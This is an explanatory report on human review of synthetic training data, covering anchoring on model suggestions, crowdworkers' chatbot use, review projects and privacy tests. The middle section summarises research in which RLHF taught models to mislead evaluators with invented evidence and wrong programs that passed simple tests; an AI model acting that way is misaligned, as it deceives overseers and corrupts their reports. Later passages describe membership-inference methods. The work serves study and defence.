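The suggestions saved no time. Only the assisted groups were asked how helpful the suggestions were, which took up some of their extra time. But both the plain-text and highlighting groups answered that question, so it doesn't explain why the plain-text group took 12 seconds longer. Reading a suggestion and comparing it with the quotation also takes time.

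Assisted annotators felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed the built-in test questions about as often as the unaided group.

If the unaided majority was right, a rough calculation shows that the assisted groups of five, deciding by majority, accepted at least 68 percent of GPT-4's wrong suggestions. On that assumption, 60 of every 100 labels GPT-4 suggested were wrong, and the groups accepted at least 81 of every 100. Even if those 81 included all 40 correct labels, the other 41 were among the 60 wrong ones.

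The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose also rose, from 8 percent when they worked unaided to 38 percent when the form highlighted those labels. A team that judged its data by agreement would have seen this as an improvement, even though the annotators had only been shown the same suggestions.

The effect also distorts later tests of the models. Schroeder and colleagues scored the models with F1, here counting shared labels instead of shared words. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the majority labels of people working unaided, but each scored 0.79 against the majority labels of people who had seen that model's suggestions. One label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 quotations to 19, enough to change what a health department would conclude from the conversations.

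The same thing could happen at Alder Freight if its experts built a test set by approving the generator's answers. A model trained on that generator's output would then look better than it was, because the test would contain some of the same mistakes.

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 labeled Polish texts for 24 qualities, such as joyful or ironic. Two annotators corrected its labels on 40 texts, and agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80 percent of the time. When the team hid the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50 percent longer, so they showed the labels again for the next 160 texts.

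The annotators saved a third of the time, probably because they only had to change the labels they disagreed with. But their agreement can't show whether the suggested labels were harmless, because seeing the same suggestions raises agreement even when the suggestions are wrong. Nobody had established the correct labels, and two annotators are too few to separate a slight effect from chance.

### From opinions to facts

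Labelling a conversation is partly a matter of opinion. With 20 labels to consider, unaided people probably overlooked some that fitted, so part of the shift towards GPT-4's labels may have been an improvement. A leave deadline, by contrast, is set by the policy, so a reviewer who reads the policy can see that a suggested deadline is wrong. Anchoring should therefore be weaker when people check facts against a document, provided that they read it.

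Reviewers catch fewer errors when reporting them takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports, a task with right answers. Participants who had to correct each figure they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Many review tools also make rejecting a suggestion more work, requiring a correction or a comment, while accepting it takes one click.

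A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, and participants' attitudes mattered more. They had answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task, and those who were sceptical caught more of the errors. The sceptics were also more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting everything. A team choosing reviewers could ask about these attitudes, though a trial on examples that have already been checked measures the ability to catch errors more directly.

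Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who corrected suggested labels made more systematic errors and fewer random ones than people who labeled from scratch. Having several people vote on each label does little to correct systematic errors.

So the effect in the vaccine experiment carries over to fact-checking in direction but not in size. A reviewer at Alder Freight who sees "By 31 March" next to the policy is likely to look for that date, find it, and stop reading before reaching the exception.

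### Answers that sound right

Tone can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers then marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the texts themselves.

| Style of the answers | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated the prompt: crowdworkers | Misstated the prompt: researchers |
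|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The last two columns are the closest to a test of whether an answer is grounded, since the prompt for a summary contained the whole article. In both comparisons, the crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers rated only roughly 60 answers per style, so the differences between styles in their columns could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is far too large to be.

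Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for several kinds of error, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, which left little time to look anything up.

A developer could ask the generator to write less confidently, but an instruction to sound unsure raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent. Crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and factual errors lowered those ratings much less than refusals did. A model trained on preference pairs based on such ratings can therefore learn to sound confident.

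Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. This method usually relies on a separate scoring model that predicts people's approval. The team used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They rewarded a second model of that size, which wrote programs, for passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

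People then judged the answers on 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether they came from before or after the training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted approval of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences from a public chat site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
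| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, while approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments, selective quotations and invented evidence that people found more convincing. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and passed all the tests the evaluators thought of. When the team rewarded correctness instead, people accepted wrong answers far less often.

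The 35 people who judged the question-answering model had experience in careful reading and had a reason to try, since they earned twice as much for a correct judgement. But they had only three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which take around 15 minutes to read at a normal pace. They therefore had to search for the relevant part or trust the model's argument. A reviewer working from a 60-page technical standard is in a similar position, but a four-sentence leave policy is short enough to read in full.

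Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 pairs are wrong and a reviewer accepts 90 percent of the correct ones. If the reviewer's false-acceptance rate rises from 41 to 65 percent, the share of errors among the accepted pairs rises from about 10 to 15 percent, even though the generator is no less accurate and the reviewer works as hard as before. This matters for teams that train on their reviewers' preferences and then ask the same reviewers to check the next model's output.

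Wen and colleagues used small models in 2024, so their figures are weak evidence of how persuasive a current model's mistakes are. The incentive to produce persuasive mistakes remains wherever developers reward models for approval from people who lack the time to check the output.

### Reviewers who use language models themselves

Some reviewers may hand the work to a chatbot. In an early study, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers used keystrokes and a program that recognises generated text to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

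A few weeks later, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that many researchers use, and estimated the rate of model use at around 30 percent (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Asking workers directly not to use a model and showing the text as an image to prevent copying reduced the estimate from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. But workers who received the direct request included less of the essential information in their summaries.

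Newer figures on crowd workers' use of language models differ widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a model or who repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere. They flagged 8 percent of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. All the participants had approval ratings above 98 percent, so a high rating did not guarantee that people wrote their own answers.

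The Prolific figure comes from only 50 people, so its 95 percent interval runs from 3 to 19 percent. The method also misses anyone who retypes a model's answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 34 percent of Prolific participants admitted using a model for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey of researchers, 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds had noticed model-generated ones.

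Even with copy and paste blocked on Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5 percent of participants used a model, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. In the version without the block, about 41 percent of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so one person or group may have controlled several accounts. Votes from such accounts wouldn't be independent.

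All these measurements concern written answers. Reviewers who only have to click "accept" or "reject" gain less by pasting the task into a chatbot, but a long source document makes it tempting. If they do, the team gets a model's judgment when it paid for a person's, and the reviewer may have sent a private document to an outside company.

Programs that recognise generated prose are no help with clicks. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing reviewers on examples that a model labels the same way. The score for a reviewer is

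(how often the reviewer and a colleague give the same verdict on one example) − (how often their verdicts match on two different examples)

Suppose a model accepts 100 pairs about Alder Freight, and two careful reviewers reject the same ten. They agree on every pair, while one reviewer's verdict on a pair matches the other's verdict on a random different pair about 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The score is the difference between these two rates, or 0.18. A reviewer who accepts all 100 pairs, whether by copying the model or by not reading them, matches a careful colleague 90 percent of the time in both comparisons and so scores zero.

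The method needs a model whose labels resemble the ones the reviewer copied. Zhang and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated cheats to real labelling data. It can detect reviewers who copy or guess, but it may miss someone who looks at each example before deciding whether to follow the model.

### Remedies

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two general approaches that designers have tried for over-reliance. One is to try to make people consider the evidence for themselves. The other is to explain the system's output or show how certain the system is, so that people can tell when to trust it. The experiments on fact-checking give more support to the first approach.

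Reviewers could record a verdict before seeing the model's. Both labelling experiments had unaided groups, who never saw a suggestion, but neither tested having people answer first, then see the model's answer and decide whether to change their own. For question-answer pairs, hiding a model judge's verdict isn't enough, because the generator's answer is also a suggestion. The reviewer would have to answer the question from the document before seeing the generator's answer. This takes longer, so a team could reserve it for questions about rules with exceptions.

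*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review tool from Singapore's government technology agency for testing applications such as a personnel chatbot. Reviewers see a model judge's label and the evidence it highlighted, but they have to pick a label from the list themselves because the designers feared that an "approve" button would encourage people to agree with the judge. The pilot collected eight users' opinions of the tool but didn't measure whether they caught more errors with it.

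Requiring reviewers to choose every label themselves may not stop them from following the model. In the vaccine experiment, people who saw text suggestions had to do this, and their labels still moved strongly towards GPT-4's. Picking from a list may still help if it makes disagreeing with the model no more work than agreeing, since the emissions experiment suggests that the difference in effort matters.

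*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether showing reviewers the relevant passage helps them catch errors. Participants checked generated answers about three articles on endangered animals, and about 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the question and the generated answer, and a third saw a model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

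People given the three paragraphs worked faster than those given the full article and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them trusted the answers more and caught fewer errors. The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, though its explanations sometimes contradicted the wrong ones anyway.

The wrong answers in this test mostly contradicted the articles, for example by placing a Scottish study in Canada. When an answer leaves out an exception, the error is harder to catch from the passages the program returns. For the answer "By 31 March", the program will return the rule on carrying over leave, but it may miss an exception three pages later. For complicated answers, Irons and colleagues suggest giving people the whole document. A search that also returned every other passage about the same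 rule might do better, but they didn't test one.

Adding a model's reasoning or confidence to its verdict on whether a statement is true doesn't necessarily make people more critical. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people shown either addition tended to rely too much on the verdict. Showing them two model outputs with opposing verdicts seemed to reduce this overreliance, perhaps because they then had to decide between the two.

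*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar test on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. When the model's first choice was right, participants who saw its two most likely answers did 17.4 percentage points better than unaided people. When it was wrong, they did 5.3 points better, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing two answers therefore helped people recognise a right answer more reliably than it helped them reject a wrong one. For the leave deadline, a reviewer might see "By 31 March" beside the version with the parental-leave exception, which would give them a reason to check whether the exception exists. The comparison would not help if both answers omitted the exception.

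**Model critics.** A critic is a model that points out possible errors in an answer. For Alder Freight it might write, "The last sentence of the policy gives a later deadline for employees on parental leave." A reviewer can check that remark in seconds, but not a bare verdict that the answer is wrong. This makes critics promising for document-based data. The poor results for explanations aren't direct evidence against critics, because those explanations mostly defended the answers.

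A critic can flag errors that don't exist, and a reviewer may check less carefully when it flags none. Wen and colleagues list critics among the ways to help human evaluators, and note that researchers had rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. Their experiment didn't include a critic, so it can't show whether one would have lowered the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which was 65 or 70 percent.

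A team can run that test with its hidden test questions by showing the critic's remarks to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers. If reviewers accept 40 percent of wrong pairs without the critic and 25 percent with it, about 150 judgements of wrong pairs in each half would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The team should also include correct pairs, to measure how many good examples reviewers reject because of the critic's remarks.

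## Reports from projects that used crowds, volunteers and experts

Researchers who run an experiment on reviewers know in advance which answers are wrong, so they can count the errors people catch. A team building a real dataset usually doesn't know this, but it can describe how it organised the review and what the reviewers changed, and it can test a model trained on the reviewed data.

### SYFTER: crowdworkers and business news

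Maufe, Ravenscroft and colleagues (2022), in *A Pipeline for Generating, Annotating and Employing Synthetic Data for Real World Question Answering*, describe a project that resembles the Alder Freight example. The team turned a private collection of business news into question-answer pairs, paid crowdworkers to review every pair, and trained a model on the result. They called the dataset SYFTER.

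Each source document was a paragraph or a sentence. Programs first discarded fragments, lists and passages that looked like contracts. T5, a small Google model, then picked out phrases that could be answers, and a second copy of T5 wrote a question to fit each phrase. From a sentence about a law firm's new partner in Munich, for example, the models took the partner's name as the answer and wrote "Who is the new partner of Ashurst in Munich?" The pipeline dropped questions that a grammar model rejected and answers that did not appear word for word in the text.

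This method mostly produces questions about names, dates and numbers. It would probably pick "31 March" as an answer from Alder Freight's policy, but no single phrase in the policy contains both the deadline and the parental-leave exception.

The team recruited reviewers on Prolific. It first ran three pilots, each with ten new people. Afterwards it contacted participants whose judgements looked odd, found out what they had misunderstood, and revised the instructions. In the main round, each group of three people reviewed 2 percent of the dataset, or about 22 pairs, which implies roughly 150 reviewers. Each group decided labels by majority vote. Pay averaged at least £15.50 an hour.

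A reviewer saw the source text, the question and the answer, and worked through them in this order:

1. Decide from the text alone whether the question is relevant and answerable. If it isn't, mark it as unsuitable and go to the next pair.
2. Rewrite the question if it does not read naturally.
3. Judge the answer as inadequate, adequate, or precise and correct. Rewrite it if it is inadequate or does not read naturally.

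Reviewers could not submit a pair until they had rewritten the poor text or marked the question as unsuitable. This extra work may have led them to accept more faulty pairs, as a similar requirement did in the experiment with emissions figures. Majority voting works less well for rewriting than for labels, since three people will rarely write the same correction. Maufe and colleagues do not explain how they chose between versions.

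An answer counted as adequate if it answered the question but left out details or added unnecessary ones. The answer "By 31 March" could therefore have passed without correction, although it is false for employees on parental leave. A team with a similar scale should tell its reviewers that a missing exception makes an answer wrong.

The crowdworkers reviewed 1,117 question-answer pairs. In 69.7 percent of them, the question was suitable and the answer was correct. Some input from the reviewers was needed for 48.6 percent, which includes pairs with unsuitable questions but not those with answers that were merely imprecise. The two groups overlap because a correct answer can still be badly worded.

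### A gain that may not exist

Maufe and colleagues then fine-tuned ALBERT, a small model that answers a question by selecting words from a text. They trained it on the reviewed pairs, on SQuAD 2.0 (a large public set of questions about Wikipedia), or on both. They tested the models on 117 reviewed pairs from documents they had kept out of training. For an unanswerable question, the model had to decline to answer.

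| Training data | F1 on answerable questions | Unanswerable questions it declined | Overall F1, as published | Overall F1 with 92 answerable and 25 unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 91.09 | 12.16% | 65.25 | 74.2 |
| Reviewed pairs | 59.71 | 72.00% | 63.34 | 62.3 |
| Both | 83.24 | 40.00% | 74.00 | 74.0 |

The paper's main result is that overall F1 rose from 65.25 to 74.00, but those two scores don't seem to come from the same test. The scores of the two models trained on reviewed pairs fit a test of 117 questions, 25 of them unanswerable. The first row doesn't fit that test, because the model declined 12.16 percent of the unanswerable questions, and no whole number out of 25 gives that percentage. The row fits a test of 226 questions, 74 of them unanswerable, where the model declined 9 of the 74.

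The model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 therefore seems to have been tested on a larger share of the questions it answered worst. The last column of the table shows every overall score recalculated for the same mix of questions, and the gain disappears. (The one-point difference in the second row looks like a misprint.) The questions in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so the recalculation doesn't prove that the reviewed pairs were useless. But the published figures are not good evidence of an overall improvement.

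The separate scores are more informative because they show that adding the reviewed pairs made the model better at declining unanswerable questions and worse at answering the others. Human review probably contributed to the improvement, since every unanswerable example in SYFTER was a question that the generator had written as if it had an answer and that reviewers had marked as unsuitable.

Maufe and colleagues compared document filters and model settings in their appendices, but never trained a model on the same pairs without review. They suggest that the unreviewed pairs might have helped considerably, though these would have included no unanswerable examples. The test labels also came from the same pool of reviewers, so a model's score partly reflects how well it learned what those people considered unsuitable.

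### OpenAssistant: thousands of volunteers

OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write training data and to review it. More than 13,500 people took part. The 2023 dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and models wrote only 8,576 of those messages. The project therefore offers evidence about organising a large group of reviewers, but very little about synthetic data.

The website divided the work into small tasks, such as writing a prompt, replying as the assistant, rating a message or ranking several replies. Three people reviewed each message, and the acceptance threshold was 0.6. If that number refers to the share of favourable reviews, a message needed at least two of the three to pass. Three people also ranked the replies to each prompt, and a program combined their rankings using the ranked pairs method.

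The ranking instructions put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. They ranked a reply that admitted to not knowing below a correct reply but above a wrong one. A rule like this helps with questions that a document doesn't answer. If someone asks whether Alder Freight's employees can sell unused leave, "The policy doesn't cover this" should rank above an invented "No".

Volunteers earned points for their work and gained more when others ranked their replies highly. They lost points for messages that others marked as spam. A "Trollboard" listing the contributors with the most negative labels and reports helped the small team of moderators decide whose work to inspect.

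Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation with a program that detects offensive language. The program's average obscenity score was 1.97 percent for deleted messages and 0.57 percent for those that were kept. Moderation evidently removed some offensive text, but the test doesn't measure whether volunteers noticed wrong facts.

A large number of volunteers doesn't guarantee a wide range of judgement. Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89 percent were men, and the median age was 26. The project sent the survey through its chat server, so the results probably over-represent active members. But a small number of people contributed much of the data, so their tastes count for more than they would if all 13,500 volunteers had contributed equally.

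Training on the conversations had mixed results. It raised the average score of Falcon-40B, an open model, from 72.3 to 74.0 on a group of standard tests, but the smaller Pythia-12B's score stayed at 60.3. Further training on the volunteers' rankings raised a 30-billion-parameter Llama model's chat rating from 979 to 1,068 but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15.

Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the rankings helped less than they had hoped because volunteers ranked replies written by people. The model then had to improve its own replies, which may have had different faults. A team that wants preference pairs about a leave policy should therefore have reviewers compare answers from the model it is training, as the developers of Tülu 3 did with some of their pairs.

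### Data Is Better Together: rating only the prompts

In early 2024, Argilla and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, asked volunteers to rate human-written and synthetic prompts. Hugging Face's *Data is better together* (2024) reports that 350 people contributed more than 11,000 ratings in a few days. Data is Better Together's *Prompt Ranking Project* gives final figures of more than 385 people and 10,331 prompts, after a week of preparation and two weeks of rating. The volunteers rated the human-written prompts higher.

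Argilla then kept the prompts with more than one rating and an average of at least 4, which left 1,832, or 18 percent of the total. With so few ratings per prompt, one generous or careless volunteer could decide whether a prompt was included.

The volunteers judged only the prompts. Mistral Large, a commercial model, later wrote the answers, according to Argilla's *distilabel-spin-dibt*. Argilla used them as reference answers in self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains a model to prefer a reference answer to one of its own, then repeats the process with new answers from the model. The training therefore treated each reference answer as the better of the two, although no one had compared them.

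*Community and Data Quality Are More For Alignment*, a post about the experiment, describes it as a way to replicate SPIN with 1,800 prompts instead of 50,000 examples. Argilla credits the volunteers' selection of prompts for the result, but Argilla also changed the model that wrote the reference answers. A fairer test would compare the chosen prompts with 1,832 random ones from the same collection, using Mistral Large to write the reference answers for both. Argilla's instructions cover only the highly rated prompts.

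Rating prompts is still a sensible use of volunteers, because a person can judge a short question quickly. Hugging Face later chose 500 of the best prompts for translation, and volunteers completed the Dutch and Russian versions. In document-based data, however, each question is paired with an answer, which prompt ratings don't check. Volunteers might give the question about carried-over leave top marks and never see that the answer omits the exception.

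### InstructLab: reviewing the seeds

InstructLab, the IBM and Red Hat project, had reviewers check submissions before a model generated data from them. Members of the public could propose a skill, such as a writing task, or knowledge from a document. To propose a skill, they submitted one file of sample questions and answers and another that cited the sources, according to InstructLab's guide for contributors.

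Reviewers called triagers checked each submission and passed the promising ones to a smaller group for approval. *Triaging contributions*, the project's guide for them, lists the checks. A skill needed at least five examples, raised from three in March 2024. Triagers looked for personal information and hateful content, and asked whether the examples could actually improve the model. They could reject a submission for several reasons:

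- The model already answered the sample questions well.
- The examples repeated one another or did not match the proposed skill.
- An answer gave only the result when the question required several steps of reasoning.
- A language model had obviously written the answers.

The folder name also mattered because the pipeline inserted it into the generator's prompt. A triager who was unsure asked the others, and if doubts remained, the approvers decided; the reviewers did not vote. Anything related to safety went to the approvers.

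InstructLab ran its generator only after reviewing a contributor's submission. According to the project's overview, if generation failed, the submission went back to the contributor, and if it succeeded, the data went into the next update of the model. The triage guide mentions checking whether the generated instructions make sense, but only as something the project might automate later.

A few reviewers can check the seeds for a very large dataset. *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024) describes 1.2 million generated examples. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on them scored 7.23 on a chat test, compared with 6.65 for Meta's chat version, which relied on human annotators. Because the two models differ in their whole training method, the scores do not show how much reviewing the seeds contributed.

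Reviewing seeds also cannot catch errors that the generator introduces. If five excellent seed examples about Alder Freight's leave policy each include the exception, the generator is more likely to include exceptions elsewhere. But it may still omit them, and a triager who sees only those five examples won't see the omissions.

In September 2025, InstructLab (2025) announced that it was splitting into separate tools, including SDG Hub. A week later, its owners made the public collection of submissions read-only. A company can still copy the procedure with its own staff as triagers, which suits private documents better.

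### MeditronFO: clinicians rewrite the prompts

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) had clinicians revise the prompts that generated training data for a set of medical models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote about 338,000 questions for this data. Some imitated existing exam questions or difficult cases written by clinicians, and about 130,000 came from 14,192 clinical guidelines. The generator received each guideline whole, so its input included exceptions that appeared pages after a rule.

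Before the final run, four clinicians examined the draft prompts and some sample questions. Their experience included infectious disease, surgery, children's medicine and humanitarian work. They made these changes:

- **Older treatments.** The draft told the generator to avoid "controversial, outdated, or unproven treatments". The clinicians narrowed this because the word "outdated" could backfire in places with few resources, where an older treatment may be the only one available.
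- **Context.** They had the prompts ask explicitly for the patient's circumstances and the course of the disease. The final versions request a clear timeline, the location and any travel.
- **Evidence.** The draft required questions as well as answers to be evidence-based. The clinicians limited this to the answers, which leaves room for patients' mistaken beliefs.
- **Sources and wording.** They excluded low-quality guidelines and removed wording that assumed an American setting.

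Reviewers reading the finished examples would probably have missed the first problem, because every question can be correct even when the whole set avoids older treatments. Someone who has worked in a poorly equipped clinic can spot it in one line of the prompt.

The project also had one clinician audit 60 items from an earlier version of the data. The clinician rejected 10 of them (16.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 9 to 28 percent). Ambiguous questions were the most common fault, and some items had more than one fault.

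Two model judges then checked the same 60 items.

| What the clinician found | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 factual errors | Found 3 | Found 3 |
| 4 items with invented content | Found 1 | Found 1 |
| 10 rejected items | Flagged 9 | Flagged 8 |
| 50 accepted items | Flagged 17 | Flagged 11 |

The judges gave a low mark to most of the rejected items, but they often missed the fault the clinician had found. If the clinician was right about every item, Gemini accepted 66 percent of the good items (φ = 0.66) and 10 percent of the bad ones (ψ = 0.10), while Gemma accepted 78 percent of the good items and 20 percent of the bad ones. Using Gemini as a filter would have cut the share of bad items from 17 to 3 percent, but it would also have removed a third of the good ones. These rates are very uncertain because there were only ten bad items.

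After the audit, the team regenerated truncated answers. It also had gpt-oss-120b answer each multiple-choice question up to eight times and dropped the question if no attempt matched the answer key, which removed about 8 percent of these questions. One match was enough to keep a question, and the same model had written the key for the generated questions, so a question with a wrong key could easily pass.

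The judges still flagged 12.2 and 9.7 percent of items in samples from the final training data, and the team left those items in. The judges reported factual errors in 14.0 and 13.1 percent of the guideline questions, compared with 5.0 and 6.5 percent of the questions from existing public datasets. The audit suggests that some of these flags are false alarms and that the judges missed other errors. Even so, the generator evidently made mistakes despite being given a whole document.

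Training Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, on the full dataset raised its average score on five medical tests from 48.4 to 54.6 percent. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues left out one part of the data at a time, only removing the existing public questions clearly lowered the score on tests of medical knowledge. They did not train a model on questions from the draft prompts, so whether the clinicians' changes helped is unknown.

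### What each project checked

| Project | Who reviewed | What they saw | How their judgements counted | What the project measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYFTER | About 150 crowdworkers | Every generated pair, with its source text | Majority of three | Share of pairs needing changes, and the trained model's answers |
| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 volunteers, who also wrote the data | Mostly human-written messages | Three reviews per message, and three rankings merged into one | Offensive language, and the trained models' test scores |
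| Data Is Better Together | More than 385 volunteers | Prompts without answers | Average rating | Ratings of human and synthetic prompts |
| InstructLab | Triagers and approvers | Seed examples and their sources | Discussion, with approvers deciding | Test scores for the training method as a whole |
| MeditronFO | Four clinicians, and one for the audit | Draft prompts and sample questions, and 60 items in the audit | Discussion, and a single verdict in the audit | Share of items rejected, and the trained models' test scores |

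Of the five projects, only SYFTER had people read every generated example, and its dataset was by far the smallest. At SYFTER's rate, paying three people to spend a minute each on every pair in the Wnuan project would cost around £170,000. This explains why larger projects use people to check prompts, seeds and samples.

None of the projects compared reviewed data with unreviewed data, although SYFTER could have done so with only one more training run on about 1,000 short pairs.

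### Paid contractors who use AI or sabotage the work

The large AI companies pay many people to review model output, but outsiders learn little about how they do it. Cox (2026) gives a partial account in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media based on internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses. In some cases, under a programme called Project Lily, these are responses to real users' prompts. According to one document, projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

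The rules forbid contractors from using AI for this work. Two of the people Cox interviewed said that contractors had lost their jobs for doing so, and one said it happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Cox does not give the number of dismissals or the share of contractors who use AI. Experiments have estimated AI use among crowdworkers, but the rates varied so much between platforms that they are of little use for estimating the rate among these contractors.

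Some contractors check the work of others. They are told not to use AI detection programs, which their instructions call unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes, and work finished very quickly. The instructions advise them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and not to tell the person why they are under suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

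OpenAssistant and InstructLab also relied on recognising a model's style. OpenAssistant banned people who pasted in ChatGPT's replies and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model". InstructLab advised triagers to practise with chatbots until they could recognise the tone. These methods catch careless copying but often miss model answers that someone has rewritten.

Reviewers can also falsely accuse contractors of using AI. If 1,000 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers suspect 80 percent of them and 5 percent of the other 9,000, then 450 of the 1,250 suspects, or 36 percent, are innocent. Cox reports no measurements of how often the reviewers are right.

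Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. A spokesperson told Cox that Mercor's contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects". The company said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. Futurism reports that a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that contractors must install time-tracking software, and that some had used AI to rate the output of AI models.

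Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

Other people's ratings help against sabotage only if they cover the same examples. When one person rates each pair, every sabotaged rating enters the training data as a wrong label. Suppose three people rate each pair and the majority decides. If honest raters each pick the better answer 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, three of them will reach the correct decision in about 90 percent of cases. This falls to 80 percent if one of the three picks at random, and to 64 percent if one always picks the worse answer.

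Consistent sabotage does more damage than occasional sabotage, but it is easier to detect. A rater who is always wrong fails nearly all the hidden test questions, and a method such as Dawid-Skene can count that person's votes in reverse if most of the other raters are honest. A rater who sabotages only occasionally will pass many of the test questions, so the team would need a lot of questions to distinguish that person from a careless rater.

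## Tests and reports of privacy loss

A reviewer has to read a document to check an answer against it. This is fine for a leave policy that all of Alder Freight's employees may read. But suppose the company also wants to train a model on its files about leave disputes, which mention illnesses and family problems. Crowdworkers could check thousands of generated pairs, but they should not read those files.

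Private text can escape by three routes:

- An outside company that runs the generator receives the documents.
- Private details survive in the synthetic data, or in a model trained on them, and reach the people who use either.
- Reviewers see the documents, or answers that repeat them.

Alder Freight can close the first route by running an open model on its own machines, as the Wnuan team did. This has no effect on the other two routes. If Alder Freight uses an outside company instead, a promise to delete the text after 30 days shortens the exposure but doesn't prevent it.

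### Membership inference and planted records

Researchers usually test the second route with membership inference, in which an attacker who has a record tries to determine whether a developer used it for training. Confirming that it was used can itself do harm. If the training data consist of dispute files, anyone who can tell that a colleague's file was included learns that the colleague had a dispute.

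Researchers can test for privacy loss by planting records known as canaries in the private data. They leave similar records out and measure how well an attack tells the two groups apart. Most canaries are invented, so researchers can copy and inspect them without exposing anyone.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, studied an attacker who sees the synthetic text but has no access to the model that wrote it:

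1. They chose 1,000 test records and added a random half of them to a private dataset, with 12 copies of each. One dataset contained about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews, and another contained 120,000 news articles.
2. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on the dataset and had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size.
3. From the synthetic text alone, they estimated how probable each test record was.
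4. They divided this estimate by the average from the output of four comparison models, two of which had trained on the record. A high ratio suggests that the generator had trained on it too.

The fourth step is necessary because an ordinary sentence is probable whether or not the generator has seen it. For the third step, the most successful method counted pairs of neighbouring words:

P(w | v) = (C(v, w) + 1) / (C(v) + V)

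Here C(v, w) is how often word w follows word v in the synthetic text, C(v) is how often v occurs, and V is the number of different words. Multiplying these values along a record gives its estimated probability.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen record from the training data scores higher than one that was left out. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test records | Attacker has only the synthetic text | Attacker can query the model |
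|---|---|---|
| Real film reviews | 0.74 | 0.91 |
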